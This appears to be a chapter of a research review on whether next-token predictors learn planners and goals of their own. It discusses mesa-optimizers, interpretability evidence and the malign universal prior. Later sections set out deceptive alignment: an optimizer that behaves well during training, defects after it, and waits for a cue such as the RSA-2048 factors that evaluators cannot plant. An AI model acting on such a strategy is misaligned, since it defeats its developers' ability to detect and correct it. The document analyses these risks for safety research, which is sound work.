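The clearest examples of networks that look ahead to future actions come from games, and the main ones were trained by reinforcement learning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the explicit search through possible moves that the engine normally adds. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe identified the best move two turns ahead 92 per cent of the time. Interventions showed that the network used information about the squares involved in those future moves to choose its current move.

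Leela learned from games against itself. The network was trained to predict which moves a search would favour and who would win, so it partly learned by imitating a search for winning moves. Its look-ahead shows that a network can learn to do some of the computation whose results it is trained to predict, but not that a network trained on human games would do the same. Networks can also learn to play well by copying moves, so strong play alone is not evidence of look-ahead.

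Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to solve these puzzles. They could read from its activations the routes along which it would later push the boxes. When they changed the activations to represent different routes, the network often followed those instead. Its plans also improved when it had extra time to compute before moving.

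This is closer to searching for a good outcome than anything in the rhyming experiments, because the network forms and revises a route to a solution. However, training had rewarded it for solving puzzles, not for predicting a player's moves.

### Looking for a goal and not finding one

All these methods work best when researchers know what they are looking for. A planned rhyme, for example, ends in a particular word, and researchers can trace the computation backwards from it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may never produce one telltale word. They suggest tracing the causes of broader actions instead, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, but note that little work has done this.

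Even when researchers know what to look for, their tools can miss it. The features in Hanna and Ameisen's study come from transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate parts of the model in a more readable form. Hanna and Ameisen often found a feature for the number 1 when the answer was 1, but they found features for larger numbers less often. They could not tell whether the model lacked these features or the transcoders had failed to capture them.

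An intervention can fail because several components do the same job. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui patched the attention heads that seemed most likely to carry the rhyme to the line break. Patching three or fewer had almost no effect, but patching five together switched the rhyme in 46 per cent of attempts. A researcher who stopped at three might have concluded that the model had no plan there.

Researchers can also test only a limited number of contexts. Suppose a goal is active in a fraction p of contexts, and researchers with a perfect detector examine n contexts at random. The chance that the goal is active in none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. After 1,000 clean results, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the goal is active in less than about 0.3 per cent of such contexts. This bound does not apply to contexts unlike those in the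 sample.

A more complete explanation of the network would let researchers rule out a goal without guessing its form. For example, if a tally accounts for every prediction a network makes about a coin toss, there is nothing left for a goal to explain. No one has an explanation that complete for a language model. For now, interpretability researchers can find particular plans and show that a model uses them, but they cannot show that a model has no goal.

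## Whether limited capacity favours goal-directed shortcuts

Since nobody can yet explain everything a language model computes, some researchers reason instead about what training is likely to produce. One argument of this kind starts from the size of the network:

1. A network has limited capacity, so it cannot store the right behaviour for every context separately.
2. Most human behaviour serves some goal, so a goal and a planner (a procedure that works out how to reach the goal) can reproduce a great deal of behaviour from a short description.
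3. Training favours short descriptions.
4. A trained imitator will therefore contain goals and a planner, and where it differs from its demonstrators, it will pursue goals more single-mindedly than they do.

If the conclusion is right, a small excess loss is more worrying than it looks, because the errors are biased in one direction and could together form a competent plan.

### The original argument

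Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the first three steps in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, when discussing when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. They describe a mesa-optimizer as a compressed form of the behaviour it produces, since training has to encode only how to search for that behaviour. In their example, a network must output a path through one long maze. If the path has 2,000 left-or-right turns, say, listing them takes 2,000 bits, and a program that can solve any maze may be shorter. Training that prefers short programs might then produce a general maze-solver, even though the training used only one maze.

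They also expect varied tasks to favour search. Suppose training can do P bits of optimisation in total, where one bit halves the set of candidate networks, and the task has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can itself do x bits of search costs f(x). The remaining effort goes into tuning the network for particular situations, and all N situations have to share it. Each situation then benefits from

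(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimisation. One more bit of search adds 1 to this sum and takes away f′(x)/N, so it pays as long as f′(x) is less than N. Human writing is extremely varied, which suggests a large N. But the formula assumes that tuning for one situation never helps with another, whereas in language the same grammar and the same facts help in millions of contexts. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable assumptions.

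Hubinger and colleagues had other reservations. They expected most networks to be collections of finely tuned heuristics (rules of thumb), because developers at the time spent far more computation on training a network than on running it. They were also writing mainly about reinforcement learning. The fourth step, about an imitator's errors, goes beyond their argument. They suggest that a system able to reason about human planning could reuse that machinery for its own planning. But a network can use a planner for prediction and take the goal from the context each time, as in the example of the tenant's letter.

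### A grid with a hundred destinations

A made-up example lets us check these steps with numbers. Demonstrators walk across a grid of 100 by 100 cells towards one of 100 destinations. A network predicts each move (north, south, east or west) from the walker's cell and the destination's number. The efficient route goes east or west to the destination's column first, then north or south.

A table that lists a move for each of 10,000 cells and each of 100 destinations has a million entries of 2 bits each, or 2 million bits. A planner needs only a short program and the locations of the destinations. Each location takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so all 100 take about 1,330 bits. The planner is therefore roughly a thousand times shorter than the table, as the second premise requires.

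The demonstrators are not perfectly efficient, however. For each destination, they have a fixed habit of making some other move in 5 per cent of the cells, with each of the other three moves equally common. (A habit applies only on the first visit to a cell in each trip, because a habit of turning back could otherwise trap a walker between two cells forever.) The planner cannot produce these habits, and storing them takes about 0.37 bits per table entry, or 366,000 bits in all.

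Now take a network that has room for the planner and the destinations but not for the habits. Let d be the probability that it gives to leaving the efficient route, divided equally among the other three moves. Its average log loss per step is

−0.95 ln(1 − d) − 0.05 ln(d/3)

| Probability of leaving the efficient route | Log loss per step, in nats |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.29 |
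| 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 0 | infinite |

The loss is lowest at 5 per cent, the demonstrators' own rate. A network that represented the habits would have zero loss, so omitting them adds about 0.25 nats per step. A network that pursued the destination more consistently than the demonstrators do would have a higher loss still.

When this small network generates trips by sampling, it leaves the efficient route about three times in 60 moves, as often as the demonstrators do. The demonstrators always leave it in the same places, while the network may leave it anywhere, which makes its behaviour noisier than theirs but no more purposeful. In this example, the first three steps of the argument hold, but the fourth does not follow from them.

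The result changes if the network always makes its most probable move. It then takes the efficient route every time and reaches its destinations faster than the demonstrators. This also depends on the network's limited capacity. A larger network that had stored the habits would repeat them, because the habitual move is the most probable one in the cells where the habits apply. Both networks would still go to the demonstrators' destinations.

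A network of intermediate size, with 100,000 bits to spare, could store about 27 per cent of the habits. Training would mostly use this space for the busiest cells, which count most towards the average loss. If the network then always made its most probable move, it would follow people's habits in the cells where it had stored them and head straight for the destination elsewhere.

How much the planner saves depends on how efficient the demonstrators are. If they departed from the efficient route in half of the cells, storing the exceptions would take about 1.8 of the 2 bits per entry, and the planner would save only a tenth of the table. Limited capacity removes behaviour that has no pattern, but habits that serve no purpose can still have a simple pattern. A small network could easily keep "never walk along the top row", for example, because the rule takes only a few bits.

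Limited capacity can also distort the goals. Suppose a rarely visited destination lies three columns east of a popular one, in the same row. Storing one location for both saves 13 bits, and the correct move is the same for both destinations in 96 of the 100 columns. A network that took this shortcut would lose a little accuracy near the end of a few rare trips, and on those trips it would walk competently to the wrong place. This case comes closest to the compression argument's conclusion, but the wrong destination is still one that other demonstrators had, and nothing in the example gives the network its own destination to pursue on every trip.

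### Majority votes in chess

Chess networks behave much like the grid network when they always choose the most probable move. Developers control how often a network does this by setting the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, the network samples moves with the probabilities it has learned, and as the temperature approaches zero, it nearly always makes its most probable move.

Besides the network that outplayed its weak demonstrators, Zhang and colleagues trained two others in *Transcendence*, one on games between players rated up to 1300 and one on games between players rated up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on the 1300 group also reached about 1500, but the one trained on the 1500 group did not surpass its players.

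Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator at temperature 1 cannot outplay the best player it learned from. If the players contribute equally to the data, the imitator gives each move the average of their probabilities. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The proof takes the positions as given, so it doesn't strictly cover whole games, where earlier moves determine later positions. In the experiments, though, the networks surpassed their players only at low temperatures.

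A low temperature works like a majority vote, which filters out mistakes that only a few players make. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The improvement came mostly from large gains in a small number of positions.

Capacity plays no part in this explanation, because the theory assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. The explanation depends instead on players making different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500, which may be why that network did not surpass its players. A vote also preserves any mistake that most players share. If 60 per cent of beginners take a pawn and lose the queen, the network at a low temperature takes the pawn every time, and so does worse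 than the beginners. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors, and they don't claim that the networks found ideas a human expert could not.

### Heuristics where a short algorithm exists

The third premise, that training favours the compact solution, is easiest to test on a task with a well-known compact solution, such as addition. A table of all additions with results up to 1,000 would need about 5 million bits, while a program that adds column by column is very short.

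Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. Given "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the correct answer, 158, gets the most support overall. None of the four models appeared to use a table of answers or the algorithm that children learn.

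Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It did not fall to zero, partly because several heuristics contribute to each answer. They also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of training. Heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that was any good at it, and the researchers saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method.

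These results have two limitations. The researchers chose the categories of heuristic by hand, so they may have missed structure that people find hard to recognise. The models also receive each number up to some limit as a single token, without the separate digits used in column addition. A model that receives digits separately might learn something closer to column addition.

Whether a solution is compact therefore depends on the system that stores it. Column addition is short when written as a program with digits and loops, but a large set of overlapping rules may be easier to represent in a network. The third premise could then be true without favouring a planner, since a planner that can be written as a short program may still take many weights to represent.

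The orbit experiments in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* raise the same problem. When the researchers trained their orbit-predicting network further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between samples of the data. Newton's law is a compact description that covers all the samples, but the network did not need it to predict orbits. The simulated planets follow ellipses, and Kepler's rules for ellipses are also short and do not involve force. The experiment shows that training may not find the compact description a physicist would choose, but it does not prove that the network found a long one.

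Other evidence supports the third premise. In Soligo and colleagues' work on misaligned models, training produced a broadly harmful character more readily than a narrow habit. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that simplicity bias (a tendency to learn simple functions) can come from a network's structure, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. However, they note that evolution has to specify a brain indirectly through a much smaller amount of DNA, while gradient descent sets every weight of a network directly. The pressure to compress may therefore be weaker in networks than the example of human evolution suggests.

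### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran experiments that resemble the grid example. They trained transformers to predict the turns in taxi trips through Manhattan, given the start and the destination. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, so a table of the best turn for every intersection and destination would have about 21 million entries.

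A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. When researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, only 66 per cent of its trips remained valid. When they replaced 10 per cent, only 6 per cent did. A compact planner with a map would have worked out a new route after each replaced turn, which suggests that the model had not become one, even though it had learned from perfectly efficient trips.

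Another model, trained on random walks through the same streets, handled detours much better. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its outputs still contained physically impossible streets, and they concluded that the model had not learned the layout of Manhattan.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and reached the opposite conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. When they edited the activations in a sample of 200 cases to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination in 93 per cent of cases. They also found a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the model still made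 legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

The destination in each random-walk record was simply where the walk ended, not a place anyone was trying to reach. Knowing it still helps to predict the turns, so the model learned to use it. A network can therefore represent a goal and steer by it even when its demonstrators had none. Favouring legal turns in roughly the right direction is also much simpler than searching through possible routes.

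The model wandered as the random walks had, often passing its destination and coming back. Beckmann and colleagues found one direction in the activations that controlled this. Changing the activations along it could make the model wander even more or take nearly the shortest route. As in the grid example, the model kept its demonstrators' inefficiency although it had most of what it needed to travel efficiently. The experiment also shows that a small internal change can make an imitator much more purposeful, so further training might do the same.

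The model's errors show the effects of limited capacity, but they don't look like excessive goal pursuit. Its representations of more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions, so they overlap. On unusually long trips, the model sometimes mistook one intersection for another. Most of these mistakes were harmless, because intersections with similar representations tend to allow the same turns, but others led to illegal turns. About 16 per cent of the illegal turns came late in a trip that was still far from its destination, when a "give-up" feature was making the model more likely to stop.

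The order in which the model's abilities developed somewhat supports the compression argument. A smaller version that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training learned the compass and the legal turns before it could locate itself precisely. The models trained on shortest routes also had a working compass, although they had learned the streets poorly. A sense of direction seems to be a shortcut that needs little capacity and develops early in training. But it points to whatever destination the prompt gives, so it is not a persistent goal.

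### Speed against simplicity

A planner that searches needs time as well as storage. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a preference for short descriptions would favour mesa-optimizers, but that a preference for fast computation would work against them, because a mesa-optimizer does work at run time that training could have done in advance by finding good heuristics. They conjectured that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

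A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps to predict each token, because it makes one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one below it. Earlier positions in the text do not raise this limit, because a layer can use only what lower layers computed there. If each step of a search takes one layer, a 48-layer network cannot complete a search that needs 60 sequential steps.

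The limit also means that search takes more weights to store. A program contains the instructions for one step of a search once and repeats them in a loop. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it has to learn those instructions again for every layer that carries out a step. A network could reduce this repetition by combining one-step routes into two-step routes, then into four-step routes and so on, which covers 64 steps in six rounds. On the grid, however, it would have to track routes between 100 million pairs of cells.

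*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while making the layers wider hardly helped. Tracking a taxi's position through a long list of turns takes many sequential steps, even without any search for a route.

Chess shows how much a network can achieve within the limit. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each player means considering about 810,000 sequences. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play without explicit search. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, producing 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates and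 played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

The network could not have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches a new one. Hubinger and colleagues had thought a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Ruoss and colleagues did not examine their network's internal computation, and it may have learned some look-ahead, as the network in Leela Chess Zero did. They compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. These solved 79.5 per cent of a set of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3 per cent with 16 and 79.5 per cent with 32, so allowing more sequential steps stopped helping at about 16 layers.

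This network imitated a chess search engine's judgements, not people's moves. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a smaller network to copy Stockfish's chosen moves, which is closer to ordinary imitation. It solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for a network of the same size trained on Stockfish's estimates. Much of the gap came from the copying network having less data, because each position provides one chosen move but an estimate for every legal move.

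When the largest network rated several moves as almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between winning plans, which could turn a won game into a draw. A persistent planner would not have this weakness. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that used Stockfish to choose among such moves. The network reached grandmaster-level play by evaluating individual moves very well, without committing to a lasting plan.

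### Written reasoning

A language model can get around the limit on depth by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so results from the top layer can return to the bottom. A 48-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 48,000 layers of computation in sequence. It also uses the same weights in every pass, so it needs to store the instructions for a step of search only once. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this when they suggested that a network that can save and recall intermediate results is more likely to become a mesa-optimizer.

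A model trained only to imitate gets little practice at using its own notes, because its context during training is always recorded text. It can learn to reason in writing from people who wrote their reasoning down, but most writers leave out most of their thinking. When such a model reasons in writing, it predicts how a person would approach the problem, and its search for a solution serves that person's goal. PaLM's improvement on school mathematics came from written reasoning of this kind.

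Reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for written reasoning that leads to success. The training score then depends on what the search achieves, which strengthens the case for search, but the guarantee for imitation no longer applies.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Strong performance does not show how goal-directed a model is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities to reach a given goal. By this definition, a model that can find the efficient move from any cell of the grid but wanders on a whole trip has the skill but lacks goal-directedness. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most were not fully goal-directed.

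*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds probes of a model's internal representations to tests of its behaviour, because a model with a different goal might still behave as expected when doing so served that goal. Behavioural tests measure how well a model pursues the goal the tester has in mind, and they could give a high score to a network that was only predicting how a determined person would act.

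These studies provide little evidence about imitation alone, because assistants have had further training. To test the compression argument directly, one could train imitators of several sizes on the same record, sample from them at temperature 1, and check whether the smaller ones reach their demonstrators' goals more often than the demonstrators did. Even a positive result would not show which goals training selects, which is the subject of counting arguments.

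## How an optimizer with its own aim could sit inside a predictor

The planner in the grid example takes its destination from the prompt, as the taxi models do. A network with its own aim would plan toward the same destination whatever the prompt was. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual terms for this possibility in 2019, and defined them by what a network computes, regardless of how it behaves.

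### Mesa-optimizers and simulated agents

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system itself represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that lower the loss. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective that guides its search is called the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training loss but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce outputs with a low loss.

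A mesa-optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it has learned is an optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a second agent inside the network.

A network can also search when it predicts a simulated agent, for example by doing the tenant's planning in order to predict the letter. Taken literally, the definition covers that computation too, but the network uses the tenant's goal only to forecast what the tenant will write. In the mesa-optimizers that worry safety researchers, the outputs, which for a predictor are the probabilities themselves, are selected to serve the network's own objective, and that objective remains after the letter ends.

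Further training might turn a predictor into an optimizer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a predictor that is rewarded for being helpful. At first, it predicts what a helpful character would write. Gradient descent might then discard most of its model of the character and keep only the character's planning, which would choose the outputs directly. Training on imitation alone creates less pressure for this change, because the network still has to predict other writers.

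### Aiming at accurate predictions

The most harmless mesa-objective is the training objective itself. Suppose a network estimates the next token's probabilities, then searches for the output with the lowest expected log loss on that one prediction. The best output is the estimate itself, by the same argument that identifies the loss optimum. The search therefore returns what a network with the same estimate but no aim would output.

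By contrast, an optimizer that aims at accuracy over many predictions can gain by making the text easier to predict. Suppose a network's loss is 3 bits per token on ordinary prose and 0.1 bits on one endlessly repeated word. When the network writes 100 tokens itself, steering the text into repetition cuts its total loss, by its own internal measure, from 300 bits to about 10. Steering fails in training, where the text is already recorded. If the network gives 90 per cent probability to a repeated word that isn't in the record, the recorded token gets at most 10 per cent, a loss of at least 3.3 bits, and the rest of the record is as hard to predict as before. Such an optimizer survives training only if it steers when its output becomes its context and refrains when the record is fixed. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out that it might have to be deceptive to do so.

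They raise two further worries about predictors that manage their own thinking. One is that such a predictor might treat the outside world as another resource for computing predictions, and behavioural tests would hardly reveal this in advance. The other is that even a predictor with no aim of its own, when predicting the solution to a hard problem, might search through algorithms and run one that is itself an optimizer with a harmful aim. An agent with good aims would avoid running such an algorithm because of the harm, but a pure predictor has no reason to.

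### An aim left over from training

Training can also produce an aim that merely correlated with good scores. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but given the chance, it would scatter the dust so that it could sweep again.

Pursuing a proxy can take less computation than pursuing the goal it stands in for. Evolution favoured genes that spread, yet people care about food and pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

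For a text predictor, the proxy might be grammatical sentences. Log loss penalizes this proxy. Suppose 2 per cent of recorded sentences contain a grammatical mistake, and an optimizer that aims for grammatical sentences gives mistakes a probability of 0.01 per cent. Its excess loss is then about 0.09 nats per sentence, and training on careless writing pushes the network away from this aim. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues expect more training to remove proxies like this one. A proxy also saves less computation here than in evolution, because each token is scored separately and the network doesn't have to work out a twenty-year chain of causes.

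A leftover aim can last if it seldom conflicts with the training data. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger describes a network that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. "Reach the exit" and "reach the arrow" produce the same paths in these mazes, so they get the same score. They produce different paths in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. Likewise, "predict what these websites contained" and "predict whatever process produces text like this" agree on every recorded page but may differ on a made-up prompt. Hubinger argues that because the outputs in training are the same, which aim the network learns depends on which internal structure is easier for training to produce.

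### Predicting well for a later purpose

The remaining candidate has an aim that may be unrelated to prediction, such as gaining influence. Such an aim must either make the network's predictions less accurate or lead the network to predict accurately as a means to that aim. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues named the second possibility deceptive alignment.

They illustrate this with a small grid that has a corner A and a corner B. Training rewards the agent for reaching A, but its mesa-objective is to reach B as often as possible. The agent plays five rounds. If it fails to go to A in either of the first two, the trainers replace its objective. After those two rounds, they leave it alone. If the agent goes to B in the first round, its objective is replaced and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds and to B in the other three, it reaches B three times. An agent that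 knows these rules will therefore go to A during training and to B afterwards.

A text predictor could do something similar only if several things were true together. First, the network must search, because it has to work out that predicting a recipe or a court ruling serves its aim. Current evidence for planning inside predictors mostly concerns the next few words or a rhyme. But people make long plans, so a very good predictor of people needs some ability to plan, and gradient descent could put that ability to another use.

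The aim must also extend beyond the current prediction and the weight updates that follow it. An optimizer whose aim covers only the present pursues it right away, and training on the loss immediately works against it. Hubinger and colleagues thought long-term aims were most likely where an agent's actions have consequences that last across rounds of training. Training on a fixed record involves no such consequences, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a long-term aim as an extra step that gradient descent would have to take, though the ability to model people's long-term aims might make that step short.

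The optimizer must also understand that training selects it for accurate prediction. This knowledge helps with the task itself, for instance in predicting papers about AI, the decisions of AI companies, or which documents the people who collected the data left out. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think the benefit is small, so a predictor might lack this understanding for a long time, but they don't expect that to last forever. A network that talks about the subject doesn't necessarily have this understanding, because it can predict an engineer who understands how language models work without applying any of it to itself.

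The optimizer also needs a reason to predict well now. It must expect that inaccurate predictions would change its aim and that this threat will end. In the grid, suppose the agent thinks it has probability p of reaching the last three rounds with its aim intact. Waiting then gives an expected 3p visits to B and going at once gives one, so it waits if p is above a third. The expectation can produce this behaviour even if it is wrong. However, a network can't easily learn by trial and error that training ends, because it never gets past the end while it is learning. It would have to reach that conclusion by reasoning or begin with some doubt that conditions will stay the same. None of this establishes whether accurate prediction would in fact protect an aim from gradient descent.

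Finally, the network must detect when deviating would serve its aim. If it mistakes training for use and deviates, its loss rises, and if it never detects an opportunity, it never deviates. It doesn't have to classify every context correctly, because one cue that never occurs in training is enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that a company published as a challenge. Anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but finding them is extraordinarily hard. If an optimizer deviated only on a cue like that, its developers couldn't build a test containing the cue without first solving the problem.

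### Equal loss with different aims

Contexts outside the support have no weight in the excess loss. A network can therefore match the demonstrators everywhere in the support, serve a hidden aim everywhere else, and still have zero excess loss, just like an honest predictor. At this minimum the average gradient is zero, so training does not push the network towards honesty. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two networks agree on the probability of every recorded token.

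The loss doesn't measure a network's aim, but other features of training, such as a penalty on large weights, may still favour one of the two networks. Real networks also make mistakes, and whichever of the two makes fewer will have the lower loss, whether or not it is the honest one.

The two networks can behave differently outside the support, or when developers train them further on something else. They also compute different things, since only one of them has to check whether it is time to pursue its own aim. At zero excess loss, the hidden optimizer can't create its own opportunity, because a perfect imitator that continues a recorded opening on its own never leaves the support. Something else has to supply the unusual context, such as a user, a web page or a date after the end of the record. With a small positive excess loss, the optimizer could also deviate inside the support, as long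 as it did so rarely.

Developers can keep training the network after release, so that new contexts enter the data. Hubinger replies on AXRP that each new context still arises before training can correct the network's behavior in it, so the correction helps only if people can recover from the network's first mistake there. Some predictions are never corrected because no record exists to compare them with, such as a prediction of what a team of researchers would have written in an imagined world.

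### Five kinds of predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares the hidden optimizer with other hypotheses about what a language model might be. It starts with nine and discards four as too weak to reach human-level ability, including a loose collection of heuristics. There is reason to be less sure about discarding that one, since language models use heuristics for arithmetic and the chess network reached grandmaster level without an explicit search. The remaining five differ in what they keep track of, which the paper calls the model's "camera", and in how they turn that into an output.

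| Structure | What it keeps track of | How it chooses its output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minimiser | What the training set would contain at this point | Lowest expected loss on this prediction |
| Long-run accuracy maximiser | Prompts and correct continuations over a long period | Highest total accuracy, even at a cost now |
| Agent with another aim | How well the world fulfils its aim, for example how many paper clips exist | Best result for that aim |
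| General inductor | Every computable process that might be producing the data | Average of their predictions, weighted by probability |
| Predictor with a fixed source | One real process, such as the collection of certain websites in certain years | Its estimate of what that process records next |

All five need a good model of the world, so the comparison is about what else each must store. If the training goal were to satisfy human preferences, a system that stored the goal directly would need a long description of it. An agent with a short aim of its own could avoid storing that description by working out, each time, what its trainers wanted to see. With prediction, this would save far less storage, because "give the next token its probability" is already a very short instruction for a system that understands the world. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the case for deceptive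 alignment is much weaker for predictors than for systems with complicated goals.

The source of the data complicates this. A predictor with a fixed source has to store a description of how its text was collected, including what to do in situations the collectors never faced. An agent with another aim can infer whatever version of the source suits it, but it has to store a description of what counts as success. The outcome may depend on which description is shorter, so Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest keeping data collection as simple as possible. The general inductor has the least to store because it considers every possible source, but for the same reason an older argument about ideal predictors applies to it.

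### Agents inside a universal prior

A universal prior gives a starting weight to every computer program that could be producing the data, about 2⁻ᴸ for a program L bits long. Predicting with these weights is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out in full. As data arrive, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to what came next. If two programs have made identical predictions so far, their relative weight hasn't changed, so a program 10 bits shorter than the other still has about a thousand times its weight.

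In 2016, as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts, Paul Christiano argued that such a prior may be "malign". He later retold the argument as a story in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A very short program can generate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve there and spread.
2. They discover how simple their physics is and suspect that their world is one of the programs that somebody elsewhere is using to make predictions.
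3. They study which predictions such people would care about, and work out what data those people have probably seen.
4. They arrange matter or energy in their world so that a simple rule for reading bits out of it would produce that data, followed by a false continuation at an important moment.

Anyone using the universal prior then has two explanations for the same data. One describes our laws of physics and then specifies one particular recording on one planet. The other describes the beings' universe and a rule for reading bits out of it, and the beings make those bits match the data. Christiano expects them to choose places that are easy to specify, such as the highest-energy events in their universe, whereas nobody designed our cameras and hard drives to be easy to specify. Even if the probability that the beings attempt this is only 1 per cent, the penalty to their explanation is less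 than 7 bits.

The main objection in that discussion is that the beings can't know the rule that reads bits out of their world. In one illustration, the rule consists of 80 instructions with three possibilities each, giving 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Nothing the beings observe tells them about the rule, so intelligence doesn't help them guess it. Christiano answers that they can ignore rules that produce garbage and write to many readable places at once, and that reading an ordinary camera takes a complicated rule too. The two sides disagree about whether the share of simple rules that would read an ordinary recording is larger than the share that determined beings could control, and neither offers a way to measure either share.

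Cole Wyeth long thought the argument was mistaken, because a prior that weighs evidence properly should not be open to attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he partly accepts it. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a machine somebody built. Without that assumption, the data could as easily have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. Beings who want influence would target only decision-makers, so the hypothesis that such beings are producing the data needs almost no extra bits to specify this.

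Wyeth nevertheless guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, have enough computing power for many simulations, and contain beings who care about influencing worlds they can never visit. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against the hypothesis, though it might take the learner many years to discount it.

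The argument matters for imitation because people may act on a prediction of what a human will do before the human does it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes an inductor that predicts what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. People would consult it to avoid waiting the year, so they would act on any false answer before the true one existed.

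### Models of a human that are themselves agents

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, gives a version of the argument that doesn't involve distant universes. A Bayesian learner in effect ranks programs by their length plus their accumulated log loss in bits. A direct description of a person's brain is very long. But causes such as evolution and upbringing shape the brain, so a sufficiently clever reasoner could infer some of its features instead of storing them. Suppose the direct description takes a billion bits, and a reasoner of a million bits can infer a tenth of it. The reasoner then saves 99 million bits overall, which is an overwhelming advantage.

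A reasoner without aims would get the same saving and be harmless. Kosoy claims that reasoning of this quality can't be fully separated from choosing actions in pursuit of goals, so the hypotheses that beat the honest model would be agents. The argument depends heavily on this claim, which she bases on her own mathematical theories of how agents learn. She also found it very plausible that the language models of the time were far from this point, but she couldn't name a milestone that would mark it.

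### Do agents win the comparison?

A malign agent can noticeably affect a learner that averages over its hypotheses only if it has enough weight in the average. Suppose describing the agent takes 30 more bits than describing an honest model, because the description must include the agent's aim and the cue it waits for. The agent then has only about a billionth of the honest model's weight and barely affects the average, like the altered demonstrators in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Christiano's and Kosoy's arguments therefore both require agents with shorter descriptions than the honest model's, or at least not much longer ones.

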